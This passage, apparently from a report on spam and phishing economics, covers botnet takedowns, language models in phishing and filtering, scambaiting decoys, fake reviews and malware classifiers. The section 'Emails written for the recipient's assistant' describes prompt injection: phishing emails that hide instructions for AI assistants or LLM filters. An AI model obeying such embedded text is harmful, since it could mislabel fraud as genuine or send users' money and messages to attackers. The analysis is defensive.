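McColo, in California, hosted the servers that controlled six major botnets. The two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. The infected computers kept running but no longer received commands. The 70% figure comes from Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam based on its filtering service for businesses.

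Recipients may have noticed a smaller drop, because much of the spam that disappeared had never had a chance of reaching an inbox. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages on some days because they were addressed to nonexistent users. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Spam from blacklisted machines also fell by more than spam as a whole.

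*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to increase again after only two weeks. According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), it grew by an average of 1.2% a day in early 2009. At that rate, spam takes about 100 days to get from 30% of its old volume back to 100%. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or holding back their output to avoid drawing attention to another hosting company. McColo was a choke point only because so many botnets had their servers in one place, and spammers could avoid that mistake the next time.

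Microsoft went further with Rustock. It got a court order, cut the botnet's control servers off from the infected computers, and then worked with internet providers to clean those computers. The number of infected addresses fell from 1.6 million in March 2011 to 703,000 in June, according to Microsoft (2011), and to 422,000 in September. Rustock's owners would have had to infect new machines as well as find new servers, which may explain why it did not come back as quickly as the botnets hosted at McColo.

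The effect on spam as a whole is less certain. Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) reports 52 billion spam messages a day in the week before the takedown and 33 billion in the days after it. But Rustock had been sending at most 13.8 billion a day that month, so it accounts for at most about three quarters of the drop. Spam had also fallen steeply in late 2010, when Rustock went quiet without any takedown. ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reports that IBM judged the March drop to be only about half as large as that earlier one.

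Symantec's figures also give little evidence that other botnets replaced Rustock's spam. Bagle had been sending about 8.3 billion messages a day since the end of 2010, so it could have moved into first place just because Rustock stopped. Spam did not return to its old level, either. Symantec's data, which Krebs on Security graphed in January 2013, show a decline from peaks of 6 trillion messages a month to just below 1 trillion. The complaints to Visa began during the same period, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to Rustock's end.

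Tycoon2FA rented out phishing pages that imitated sign-in pages such as Microsoft's. When a victim signed in, the service passed the details to the real site and stole the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. Its customers could then enter the account even if the victim had used a second factor, such as a code sent by phone. On 4 March 2026, Microsoft and Europol announced that they had disrupted the service. Microsoft had seized 330 of the service's domains under an order from a New York court (Microsoft, *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon*, 2026).

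Microsoft counted 1.2 million emails linked to Tycoon2FA in June 2026, down from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million emails in February, so nearly half of the decline came before the seizure. The volume then fell by 15% in March, 22% in April and 74% in May.

The security company CrowdStrike at first considered the takedown a failure. It saw activity drop to about a quarter of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then fully recover, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike counted the cloud account break-ins it had to deal with, while Microsoft counted emails, but both found little lasting effect in the first weeks. The later collapse may have more to do with Cloudflare, whose services had made Tycoon2FA's pages harder to scan and take down. Tycoon2FA lost access to Cloudflare, which was much harder to replace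 than the 330 domains, and was still looking for adequate hosting in June.

Microsoft found that no service of comparable size had replaced Tycoon2FA by June. It reported that in December 2025, Tycoon2FA ran 76% of the phishing sites that made visitors solve a CAPTCHA first, which keeps out security scanners. Emails leading to such sites fell from almost 12 million in March to 2.2 million in June, by Microsoft's count. That drop is hard to explain if Tycoon2FA's customers had moved to a rival that worked the same way.

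They may still do so. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), Tycoon2FA itself probably became popular because of action against two older services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. A rival, EvilTokens, was also growing fast. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) compares EvilTokens attacks in early 2026 with those of the year before, so much of that growth may have come before the seizure. In September Microsoft took down EvilTokens as well, and police arrested two people (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*, 2026).

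Over the same months, more criminals began calling people on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, often pretending to be the victim's IT help desk. By the end of June, Microsoft was detecting nearly ten times as many malicious calls a week as in mid-2025. But the number had risen by only about 80% since the start of 2026, so it must already have been around five times the mid-2025 level before the seizure. The increase in calls does not show that the takedown drove phishers from email to Teams.

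### What the law can reach

The United States has had a law against abusive commercial email since January 2004. The CAN-SPAM Act allows companies to write to strangers, but they must identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address and stop when the recipient asks. This works for businesses that have a reputation and assets to lose. The pill sellers were already breaking laws on prescription drugs, trademarks and hacking, so the act gave them one more penalty to ignore:

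expected penalty = chance of being caught × penalty

If one campaign in 10,000 led to a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100 per campaign, while the invented campaign makes $7,000 at an inbox rate of 5%. Even a fine ten times as high would not deter the spammer. The chance of being caught was low because many sellers lived in countries where American courts had little power and selling the goods was not clearly illegal. By the end of 2010, seven years after Congress passed the act, Rustock alone was sending about 44 billion messages a day.

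American law was more effective against the companies that spammers depended on. Microsoft could seize Rustock's servers and Tycoon2FA's domains without first catching the people who ran them. Google took a similar approach on 12 June 2026, when it sued a suspected Chinese group known as the Outsider Enterprise. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google accuses the group of sending 2.5 million text messages to Android users in two weeks. The texts warned of compromised accounts or undelivered parcels and linked to fake websites. Google also alleges that members encouraged one another to have Gemini, its AI model, write the code for these sites.

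Google is unlikely to collect much money from such defendants. The suit is part of a joint effort with phone companies and the police to "dismantle malicious domains", as a Verizon executive put it. The phone companies blocked the texts, and the FBI seized servers, money and the group's automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*). Google had counted 9,000 fake websites, and by early September the group's software had generated another 700 phishing pages (Mascellino, 2026, *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*). The group apparently still had the people who knew how to replace the infrastructure it had lost.

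### Payment without a merchant's bank

Cryptocurrency lets people pay each other without a bank or a card network, so in principle merchants could use it to keep selling after banks cut them off. When merchants lost their card payments in 2011 and 2012, some pharmacies accepted Western Union transfers, and software sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Cards had brought in over 95% of revenue at one large pharmacy. More people own cryptocurrency today, but a shop that accepts nothing else still loses every customer who will only pay by card.

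Phishing doesn't depend on the three banks that were so important to pill spam. Phishers don't sell anything to their victims, so they have no card-payment account that anyone could report to Visa. The companies that supply phishing software do have paying customers, but those customers are criminals who are used to cryptocurrency. Tycoon2FA collected its income in a Bitcoin wallet, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Europol take down global phishing as a service network*.

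Phishers still have to turn stolen passwords into money. In the payroll fraud of June 2026, the thief needed a bank account to receive the diverted salaries. Anyone who wants to spend cryptocurrency in shops usually has to exchange it first, and large exchanges check their customers' identities. One of them, Coinbase, helped with the Tycoon2FA takedown.

These accounts are a weaker choke point than the pharmacies' banks were. Almost any bank will do, because the account only has to look like an ordinary person's, and a thief can use a different one for each theft. Closing one account therefore disrupts little of the business. But a defender can still do something like a test purchase by answering the fraudulent email and asking where to send the salary. If the bank freezes the account before payday, a thief who paid $200 for it and would have received a $2,000 salary loses $200 instead of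 making $1,800.

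## How language models change the cost of evading and of detecting

A language model is a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. It can reword an advertisement, look up facts about a recipient or answer somebody who replies, all of which spammers used to spend their own time on. In the profit formula, these tasks affect the inbox rate d, the conversion rate r and the cost per message k. A language model does not make it cheaper to get the accounts that send spam or the bank accounts that receive stolen money.

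### What a rewritten message costs

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, report that checking 1,000 emails at 2025 prices costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. For each email, the model reads about 290 tokens (short words or parts of words) and writes about 300. Rewriting a short email uses about as many tokens, so a new version costs about a third of a cent with GPT-5.

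The next table compares that cost with what a message earns. The first two rows are the invented pill and phishing campaigns at an inbox rate of 5%, and the third is the hypothetical payroll fraud with one victim per 67,000 messages. The last row keeps that success rate but raises the theft to $123,000, the average loss per complaint about business email compromise in 2025. In this kind of fraud, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI received 24,768 such complaints that year, with losses of about $3.05 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026).

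| Campaign | Income per message sent | Left after one rewrite per recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Pill spam | 0.01 cents | −0.33 cents |
| Phishing, $2,000 per victim | 0.4 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Payroll fraud, $2,000 per victim | 3.0 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Business email compromise, $123,000 per victim | $1.84 | $1.83 |

A few very large thefts probably inflate the average in the last row. But even one victim for every 10 million messages would bring in 1.2 cents per message, more than three times the cost of a rewrite.

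A pill seller who used a language model to rewrite the message for every recipient would lose money. A million rewrites cost $3,360, while spammers paid between $3.30 and $500 to send a million messages. Model prices would have to fall by about 97% before a separate rewrite for each recipient became profitable. But the seller can send the same rewrite to many people. If a rewrite raises the inbox rate from 0.5% to 5%, it pays for itself after 38 messages.

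A spammer may need many attempts to find a version that passes. If one rewrite in 50 gets through, a working variant costs about 17 cents plus the test accounts. The variant in the invented example earned $90 an hour, so the filter would have to stop it within seven seconds to make it unprofitable. A provider that waits for users' reports can't respond that fast, so its filter has to recognise the variant the first time it appears or rely on things that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the links and the sender's reputation.

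Criminals can also buy this process ready-made. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a $6,000 kit that rewrites blocked messages, based on information from Varonis, a security vendor. If the kit raised the pill seller's inbox rate to 5%, the seller would recover the price after 67 million messages. The payroll fraudster would need three victims to recover it. The price is not evidence that the kit works that well.

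Accounts and domains can cost phishers more than the text of their emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a $1 domain lasts for about 100 emails before filters flag it, which adds a cent per email, three times the cost of a rewrite. Proofpoint, another security vendor, described an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different account and about a different property. Thirty rewrites would cost about 10 cents, while 30 Gmail accounts at $1.37 each would cost about $41. Phishers still buy accounts in bulk. In October 2026 Microsoft acted against YAM Store, a marketplace for phishing kits and stolen cloud accounts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages*).

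### How much spam models write

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three detectors of machine-written text on hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda's products had caught. They could measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing by checking emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025.

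The effect of a detector's errors depends on how common machine-written mail is:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here a false positive is a human-written email that the detector attributes to a machine. A change in the false positive rate affects the estimate for spam less than the one for targeted fraud, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If it flags 51% of spam, the true machine-written share is 63%. If human writing has changed since 2022 and the false positive rate is now 10%, the true share is 59%. For targeted fraud, with 14% flagged, the same change lowers the true share from 15% to 6%.

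The sample contains only mail that one vendor detected. If machine-written emails are better at getting past filters, their share in inboxes is higher than in this sample. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) extends the result to the average junk folder, but data from a single company's customers can't really support that.

Spammers use models more than fraudsters do, even though fraudsters can better afford them. A spammer can send one text to a million people, so the cost per message is negligible. A fraudulent request for payment may be only a few sentences long, so a model has little to write and a detector has little text to analyze. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove errors and improve their writing, and have not changed their strategies. The study also found signs that they generate several versions of the same message,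 which, like improving the writing, is inexpensive even for a pill seller.

### Does personal mail persuade more people?

Rewriting a message mainly affects the inbox rate. Personalising it is meant to raise the conversion rate, and costs more because the model has to research each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on about 7,700 employees of a German university. A program searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a matching email, such as an invitation to a conference. For comparison, a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, and other employees received a generic message sent to their whole group.

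| Type of email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the third row, which is those clicks divided by the number of emails sent instead of the number delivered. Either way, the models' personal emails drew about 2.6 times as many clicks as generic ones.

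That comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search found nothing, and these people may read their mail differently. Another 600 people, about whom public information was available, also received generic emails. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups and averaged about 6%. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

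More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Recipients with the longest profiles clicked least often. With more material, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

The whole process cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents per email, and each email took 45 seconds of computing. The researcher spent seven minutes per email, which costs 26 cents at $2.25 an hour, Heiding and colleagues' figure for the global average wage. A click therefore cost 29 cents with the models and $1.08 with the researcher, even though the researcher's emails were more than twice as likely to get a click.

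If victims increase in proportion to clicks, personalisation earns the payroll fraudster an extra 4.8 cents per message if it multiplies clicks by 2.6, but only 2.4 cents if it multiplies them by 1.8. Personalisation costs 3 cents per message, so it is profitable only at the higher factor. The thief who takes $123,000 gains more than a dollar per message in both cases.

Click rates could be higher elsewhere. The university had warned its staff that phishing exercises were coming, and the researchers used fairly small models on their own hardware. Heiding and colleagues got much higher rates in a trial with 101 people, mostly from universities, who had signed up for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing emails:

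- 12% clicked on an ordinary spam message
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts
- 54% clicked on a fully automated email
- 56% clicked on an automated email that a person had checked

Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%, and the trial cannot show that models are as good as experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, an earlier trial with 112 people, found rates of 30% to 44% for GPT's emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote by following a set method.

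Heiding and colleagues also estimated how many people an automated campaign must target to recover $16,120 in development costs. They assume each victim is worth $136 and each email requires 5 cents and a minute of somebody's time. The last column of the next table repeats their calculation with the click rate from the German university.

| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Targets needed if 54% click | Targets needed if 10.4% click |
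|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 66,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Loses money on every email |

The shares in the first column come from legitimate online marketing, because there were no credible figures for phishing. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but that figure depends on what happens after someone clicks, which neither trial measured.

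### When a model answers the replies

In the advance-fee fraud described earlier, each reply cost the scammer $20 in labour, so an absurd letter paid better than a believable one. Suppose a model now conducts the conversation. If it writes ten messages of 300 tokens and rereads the whole exchange each time, GPT-5 costs about 7 cents at 2025 prices. Rounded up to 10 cents per reply, the accounts look like this:

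| Letter | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at 10 cents per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,900 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $6,000 | $7,990 |

A believable letter is now the better choice for scammers, because they no longer need to put off sensible people at the start. They can drop the implausible stories that gave many of these letters away. This may be a bigger change than cheaper wording, because labour was the main expense in this type of fraud. Some labour remains, since a scammer may still have to recruit people whose bank accounts can receive the money.

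### Machine-written mail against existing filters

Small tests suggest that fluent text can get through spam filters. In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to the large webmail services. Gmail and Outlook let more of them through than Yahoo did. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports that existing detectors, including Gmail's filter and SpamAssassin, did worse on known phishing emails after a language model had reworded them.

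At the German university, the commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails, but the researchers had whitelisted their server for the campaign. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the filter would catch phishing from a server that wasn't whitelisted.

Heiding and colleagues' emails did face ordinary filters, which blocked some of the spam messages the researchers tried out for the control group because of their wording, but none of the AI-generated ones. The researchers had also bought fresh domains, built up a history for them by exchanging mail with their own accounts, and sent the emails in batches of ten. A pill seller could not afford that. At one domain per 100 emails, the hypothetical mailing of 100 million would need a million domains, costing $1 million to earn $10,000. These tests show that a new wording can pass when the sender mails only a few people,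 which is enough for targeted fraud.

A language model can completely reword a phishing email, but the email still has to ask for something, so some clues remain. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarises an earlier study of a detector built on several language models and trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail. The detector still reached an F1 score of 91% on a dataset of 333 machine-written phishing emails.

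### Language models as filters

Defenders can give a model the whole email and ask whether it is suspicious. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. GPT-4o detected only 15% of the phishing emails from the trial with human participants and wrongly flagged two legitimate emails. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

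The bigger problem is the small number of legitimate emails. A filter that blocks 15% of real mail would let all 18 legitimate messages through about one time in 20. Researchers would need to test a model on about 6,000 legitimate messages, with no errors, to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below the 0.05% Google reported for Gmail in 2015.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) uses a larger collection, with 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. The two models it tests recognise phishing well but have trouble telling spam from valid mail, partly because the text doesn't show whether the recipient wanted the email. The same newsletter is spam to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it, so a filter still needs users' reports and the sender's record. The instructions a company gives its model also matter a great deal. *The System Prompt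 Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that email agents could miss more than 97% of phishing under the worst settings.

Price is the main reason not to have a large model read everything. Gmail blocks about 14 billion messages a day. At $3.36 per thousand, checking just those would cost $48 million a day, or nearly $18 billion a year, close to Rao and Reiley's estimate of everything spam costs society. Google would pay less to run its own model, but probably not a thousand times less. Providers therefore have good reason to run cheap checks first and use the expensive model only on what remains:

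average cost = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check

If blacklists, authentication and a small classifier handle 99% of the messages, the cost of running the large model on the rest falls to about $480,000 a day, or 6 cents per user a year. Berjawi and colleagues' filter follows this order, using the large model last.

Whether a message is worth the expensive check depends on what a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, a phishing message in the inbox did 11.5 cents of expected harm, including the time to delete it. If the filter would otherwise deliver the message, a check that costs a third of a cent is worthwhile once the chance of phishing exceeds about 3%.

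Delay is a smaller obstacle, since few recipients would notice if a model took two seconds per message. But to check ten million blocked messages a minute at that speed, the provider would need enough computers to run about 333,000 checks at once.

Running cheap checks first also gives spammers a way around the model. Suppose the invented filter delivers everything that scores below −1.0 and sends scores between −1.0 and 2.0 to the model. To avoid the model, the pill advertisement must now lose 6 points instead of 3, which takes about six innocent words. Each word loses the spammer 2% of responses, so the advertisement keeps 89% of its buyers instead of 94%. The provider can make this evasion riskier by having the model check a random sample of the mail that scores below −1.0. If it checks one message in a thousand, a mailing of 100,000 copies produces about 100 checks, and the provider can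 use the results to retrain the cheap classifier.

### Emails written for the recipient's assistant

Many people now let an AI assistant summarise or answer their mail. The assistant receives both the user's request and the email as text, and it can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda has found phishing emails with such hidden instructions, and *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) warns of the same thing on the Malwarebytes blog. Both companies sell security products. Their reports show that phishers are trying the method, but a few examples cannot show how often it succeeds.

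If instructions in an email can manipulate the recipient's AI assistant, they change the conversion rate. A phishing email normally has to persuade a person, and the university trial shows how much people differ in what they click on. An assistant that summarises a fake invoice as genuine makes that persuasion easier. One that can forward messages or make payments might do the damage before its user reads anything. Millions of people may also use the same assistant, so an instruction that works once may work on many of them.

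Instructions in an email could also manipulate a language model that serves as a filter, because it reads what the attacker wrote. Ignoring text that the recipient cannot see helps against hidden instructions, but an attacker can also put them in plain view. A provider can limit the damage by letting the model only return a score and by counting other checks, such as the sender's reputation, separately. An assistant must be able to do more than that to be useful, but it can ask its user before it sends money or passwords.

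### Decoys that waste scammers' time

Defenders can also use models to answer scammers. In scambaiting, a decoy poses as a victim to use up the scammer's time and learn which bank account should receive the money. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports a five-month test of such a system against real scammers, with over 2,600 conversations started and more than 18,700 messages exchanged. Only 48.7% of the scammers answered the opening message, and the system obtained payment details in about 32% of the conversations in which the scammer replied.

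*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when scammers expect decoys. In the model, the scammer knows what share of contacts are decoys but not which ones. After each turn of the conversation, the scammer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the contact is a real victim. For example, a scammer who is 70% sure of facing a real victim becomes only 44% sure after a suspicious answer, if decoys give such answers 30% of the time and victims 10%. The scammer can continue, test the contact, ask for money or give up.

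The scammer gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn with a decoy and loses 20 for giving up. The program computes the best strategy for each side, then simulates 2,000 conversations per setting.

| Share of decoys | Conversations the scammer abandons | Decoys that obtain payment details | Accounts revealed per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 1% | 39.4% | about 20 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 22.9% | about 67 |
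| 80% | 77.6% | 3.5% | about 28 |

The number of accounts revealed peaks at about 81, when 45% of contacts are decoys. Beyond that, scammers give up so early that adding decoys reveals fewer accounts. The scammer's average profit turns negative when between 55% and 60% of contacts are decoys.

Those percentages depend on the assumed points. At a decoy share of 30%, a conversation with a victim earned 52.9 points on average and one with a decoy lost 32.3. If these averages stayed the same, the break-even share would be

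52.9 / (52.9 + 32.3) = 62%

which is close to the simulated result. But if the scammer also uses a cheap model and loses only a tenth as much on each decoy, the break-even share rises to 94%. The advance-fee example gives a similar answer. At $20 per reply, 300 decoys wipe out the profit from the absurd letter, while at 10 cents it takes almost 80,000. Satyam and colleagues themselves say that their thresholds are properties of the model and not forecasts.

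They also conclude that the arms race favours the defender when both sides improve at the same pace, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On the path they call equal, they always rate the decoys' skill at imitating victims higher than the scammer's skill at spotting decoys, for example 0.5 against 0.25. The two scales also have no common unit, so equal steps on them may not take equal effort or money.

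The more useful result is that the scammers' bank accounts always ran out before the decoys did. Each simulated campaign started with 50 accounts for receiving stolen money and 1,000 decoy identities, and nobody could buy replacements. These assumptions largely determine the result. Still, a bank account is plausibly harder to replace than a decoy's email address, and the decoys use up bank accounts, which language models have not made cheaper for scammers.

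Scammers can respond by writing to more people. In the simulation, the scammer's average earnings per conversation rose from 27.3 to 51.8 points when the number of contacts grew eightfold and the number of decoys stayed the same. Cheap messages make that response easier, so defenders would have to add decoys about as fast as scammers add targets.

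## Where the lessons of spam hold for other learned filters

Online shops try to remove fake reviews, security software tries to recognise harmful programs, and AI companies screen what people ask their language models to do. All of them use classifiers that somebody gains by getting past. Five questions bring out how far each case resembles spam:

| Question | Spam | Fake reviews | Malware | Misuse of language models |
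|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one success worth to the attacker? | A fifth of a cent for a pill advertisement, far more for fraud | A few extra sales | From cents for a home computer to a large ransom | Usually little, but a great deal to someone planning serious harm |
| What does an attempt cost? | A small fraction of a cent | About $19 for a $25 product | Little for an altered copy of an old program | Almost nothing until the provider closes the account |
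| Does the attacker see the result? | Yes, with test accounts | Yes, on the product's page | Often, by running the security software | Yes, in the model's answer |
| How much harm does one miss do? | A few seconds lost, occasionally a theft | Some shoppers buy a worse product | From a nuisance to a company-wide break-in | Usually little, in rare cases a catastrophe |
| What else can the defender check? | The sender's record, authentication, users' reports | Purchases, and which products share reviewers | What the program does when it runs | The account's history and identity |

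Attackers can usually see the result in all four cases, so this cannot explain why some filters hold up better than others. Spam filters have two advantages. Most spam earns so little per message that a small extra cost makes it unprofitable, and most misses do so little harm that a filter can let some spam through and still succeed. Each of the other three filters lacks at least one of these.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

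*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) is a study of Amazon sellers who bought five-star reviews in private Facebook groups. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023), a dissertation that includes the study, describes how the trade worked. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests per group, though the same people often appeared in several groups. A member bought the product on Amazon, posted the review and got the money back through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, the review could carry Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label.

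Most of the cost is the product itself:

cost of a fake review = cost of making the product + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any extra payment

The three charges in brackets come to about 17.5% of the price for many products. In one of He's examples, a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, so a fake review costs the seller $19.37. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8 after Amazon's commission, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that cost little to make relative to their price.

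Average sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week once sellers began to recruit reviewers, but many sellers also cut prices or advertised more during that time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had started buying reviews around then got almost nothing for their money, so their 78 products served as a comparison group. Relative to this group, the other products' sales rank fell by 31% (a lower number means more sales). This doesn't mean that sales changed by 31%, and only 48 of the 78 products remained after the researchers matched similar ones. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. The method adjusts for events that affected every product in a given week, but not for a sudden surge in demand for some kinds of goods.

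Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews for products whose sellers had bought reviews, and 23% of those for competing products. The 23% could include fake reviews that the researchers didn't know about, or honest ones that Amazon deleted by mistake. The median delay before a deletion was 53 days, while half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less.

This delay can determine whether a fake review is profitable. Suppose a review for the $25 product brings in one extra sale every three weeks. After 53 days it has earned about $20.19, or 82 cents more than it cost. If Amazon had deleted it after two weeks, it would have earned $5.33 and the seller would have lost $14. Even a filter that finds every fake can leave the business profitable if it is slow, and the same is true of filters facing new variants of spam.

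### Checking the reviewers instead of the reviews

Hollenbeck told Nautilus (*How can we spot fake product reviews?*) that many programs trained on the text of reviews work poorly because paid reviewers have a strong reason to write something that passes Amazon's filter. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, compared text with other evidence. They trained classifiers to tell about 1,500 products with bought reviews from 2,714 competitors:

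| Evidence | Products with bought reviews caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 34% | 21% |
| Text of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Ratings, timing and similar details | 75% | 14% |
| Reviewers shared with other products | 80% | 16% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

The rows balance the two kinds of error differently, but detection by shared reviewers also scored higher than detection by text on a measure that covers every possible threshold (0.890 against 0.857, where 1 is perfect). Ordinary products get their reviews from millions of different customers, while sellers who buy reviews draw on the same fairly small pool of people. A reviewer can reword a review for free, but hiding the connection between sellers is harder and, like faking a sender's reputation, costs money, because a seller would have to find reviewers who had not worked for other sellers.

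The researchers tested on a random fifth of the products, so the results do not show how well the method would work once sellers knew about it. False positives are a more immediate problem. If sellers had bought reviews for one product in ten, the best classifier would flag more products wrongly than correctly. He et al. therefore prefer ranking suspected products lower in search results to banning their sellers. A ban would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for a rival's products, much as a company could poison a spam filter to hide a competitor's bid.

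Language models have made a review's wording even less useful as evidence that it is fake. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people recognised AI-written reviews no better than chance, and language models did about as badly. But a model saves a seller on Amazon very little, because somebody still has to buy the product. On a site that accepts reviews without a purchase, a fake may need only an account and a paragraph of text.

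### When the defender gains from a miss

A mailbox provider has little to gain from delivering spam, but Amazon earns a commission on every sale that a fake review brings in. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) modeled the Amazon marketplace and estimated that fake reviews cost consumers about 24 cents net, or 1% of a typical purchase. In the model, Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed all fake reviews, and more if shoppers didn't notice the change. In a later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though they still find limits to a platform's incentive to police them. It is therefore unclear whether fake reviews help or hurt Amazon, but either way it has less incentive to remove them than a mailbox provider has to block spam.

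The harm falls mostly on others. In the study described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest competitors sold 4.4% fewer. Since October 2024, US rules have allowed penalties of almost $52,000 for each violation. A seller who makes 82 cents from a fake review would lose money on average if the chance of paying that penalty were higher than about 1 in 63,000. But the penalty may be hard to collect, because 84% of the sellers whom He could trace through American trademark records were in China.

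The trade in fake reviews has survived both the deletions and the new rules. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) finds that fake-review markets still operate openly, often through Facebook. It is hard to say whether Amazon's filter has become better or worse in the meantime. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that outsiders and regulators usually cannot get the internal data that platforms use to spot fakes.

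### Malware detectors and the passage of time

Malware detectors face a similar problem. Programmers can change how a harmful program looks without changing what it does, and can often test the new version on their own computer against the security software that victims use. Such security software is therefore more like SpamAssassin, which any spammer could download, than like Gmail's filter.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) note in *TESSERACT* that some Android malware classifiers nevertheless had published F1 scores of up to 0.99, which would leave almost nothing to improve. They blame the two biases that also distort tests of spam filters: random mixing of old and new samples, and an unrealistic proportion of malware. To measure the effect, they tested three published classifiers on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years.

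An invented example shows how much each bias can matter. Malware comes in families that share code. A classifier catches 98% of the malware from families it has trained on and half of the malware from new ones, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, so the classifier catches close to 98% of the malware in the test. In real use, it trains on this year's apps and has to judge next year's. If 40% of next year's malware comes from new families, it catches about 79%.

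| How the test divides the apps | F1 if half the apps are malware | F1 if a tenth are malware |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 98% | 91% |
| Training on this year, testing on next year | 87% | 80% |

All four cells describe the same classifier. A reader who saw only the first would expect it to make hardly any mistakes, but in use it would miss a fifth of the malware, and nearly a fifth of its alarms would be false.

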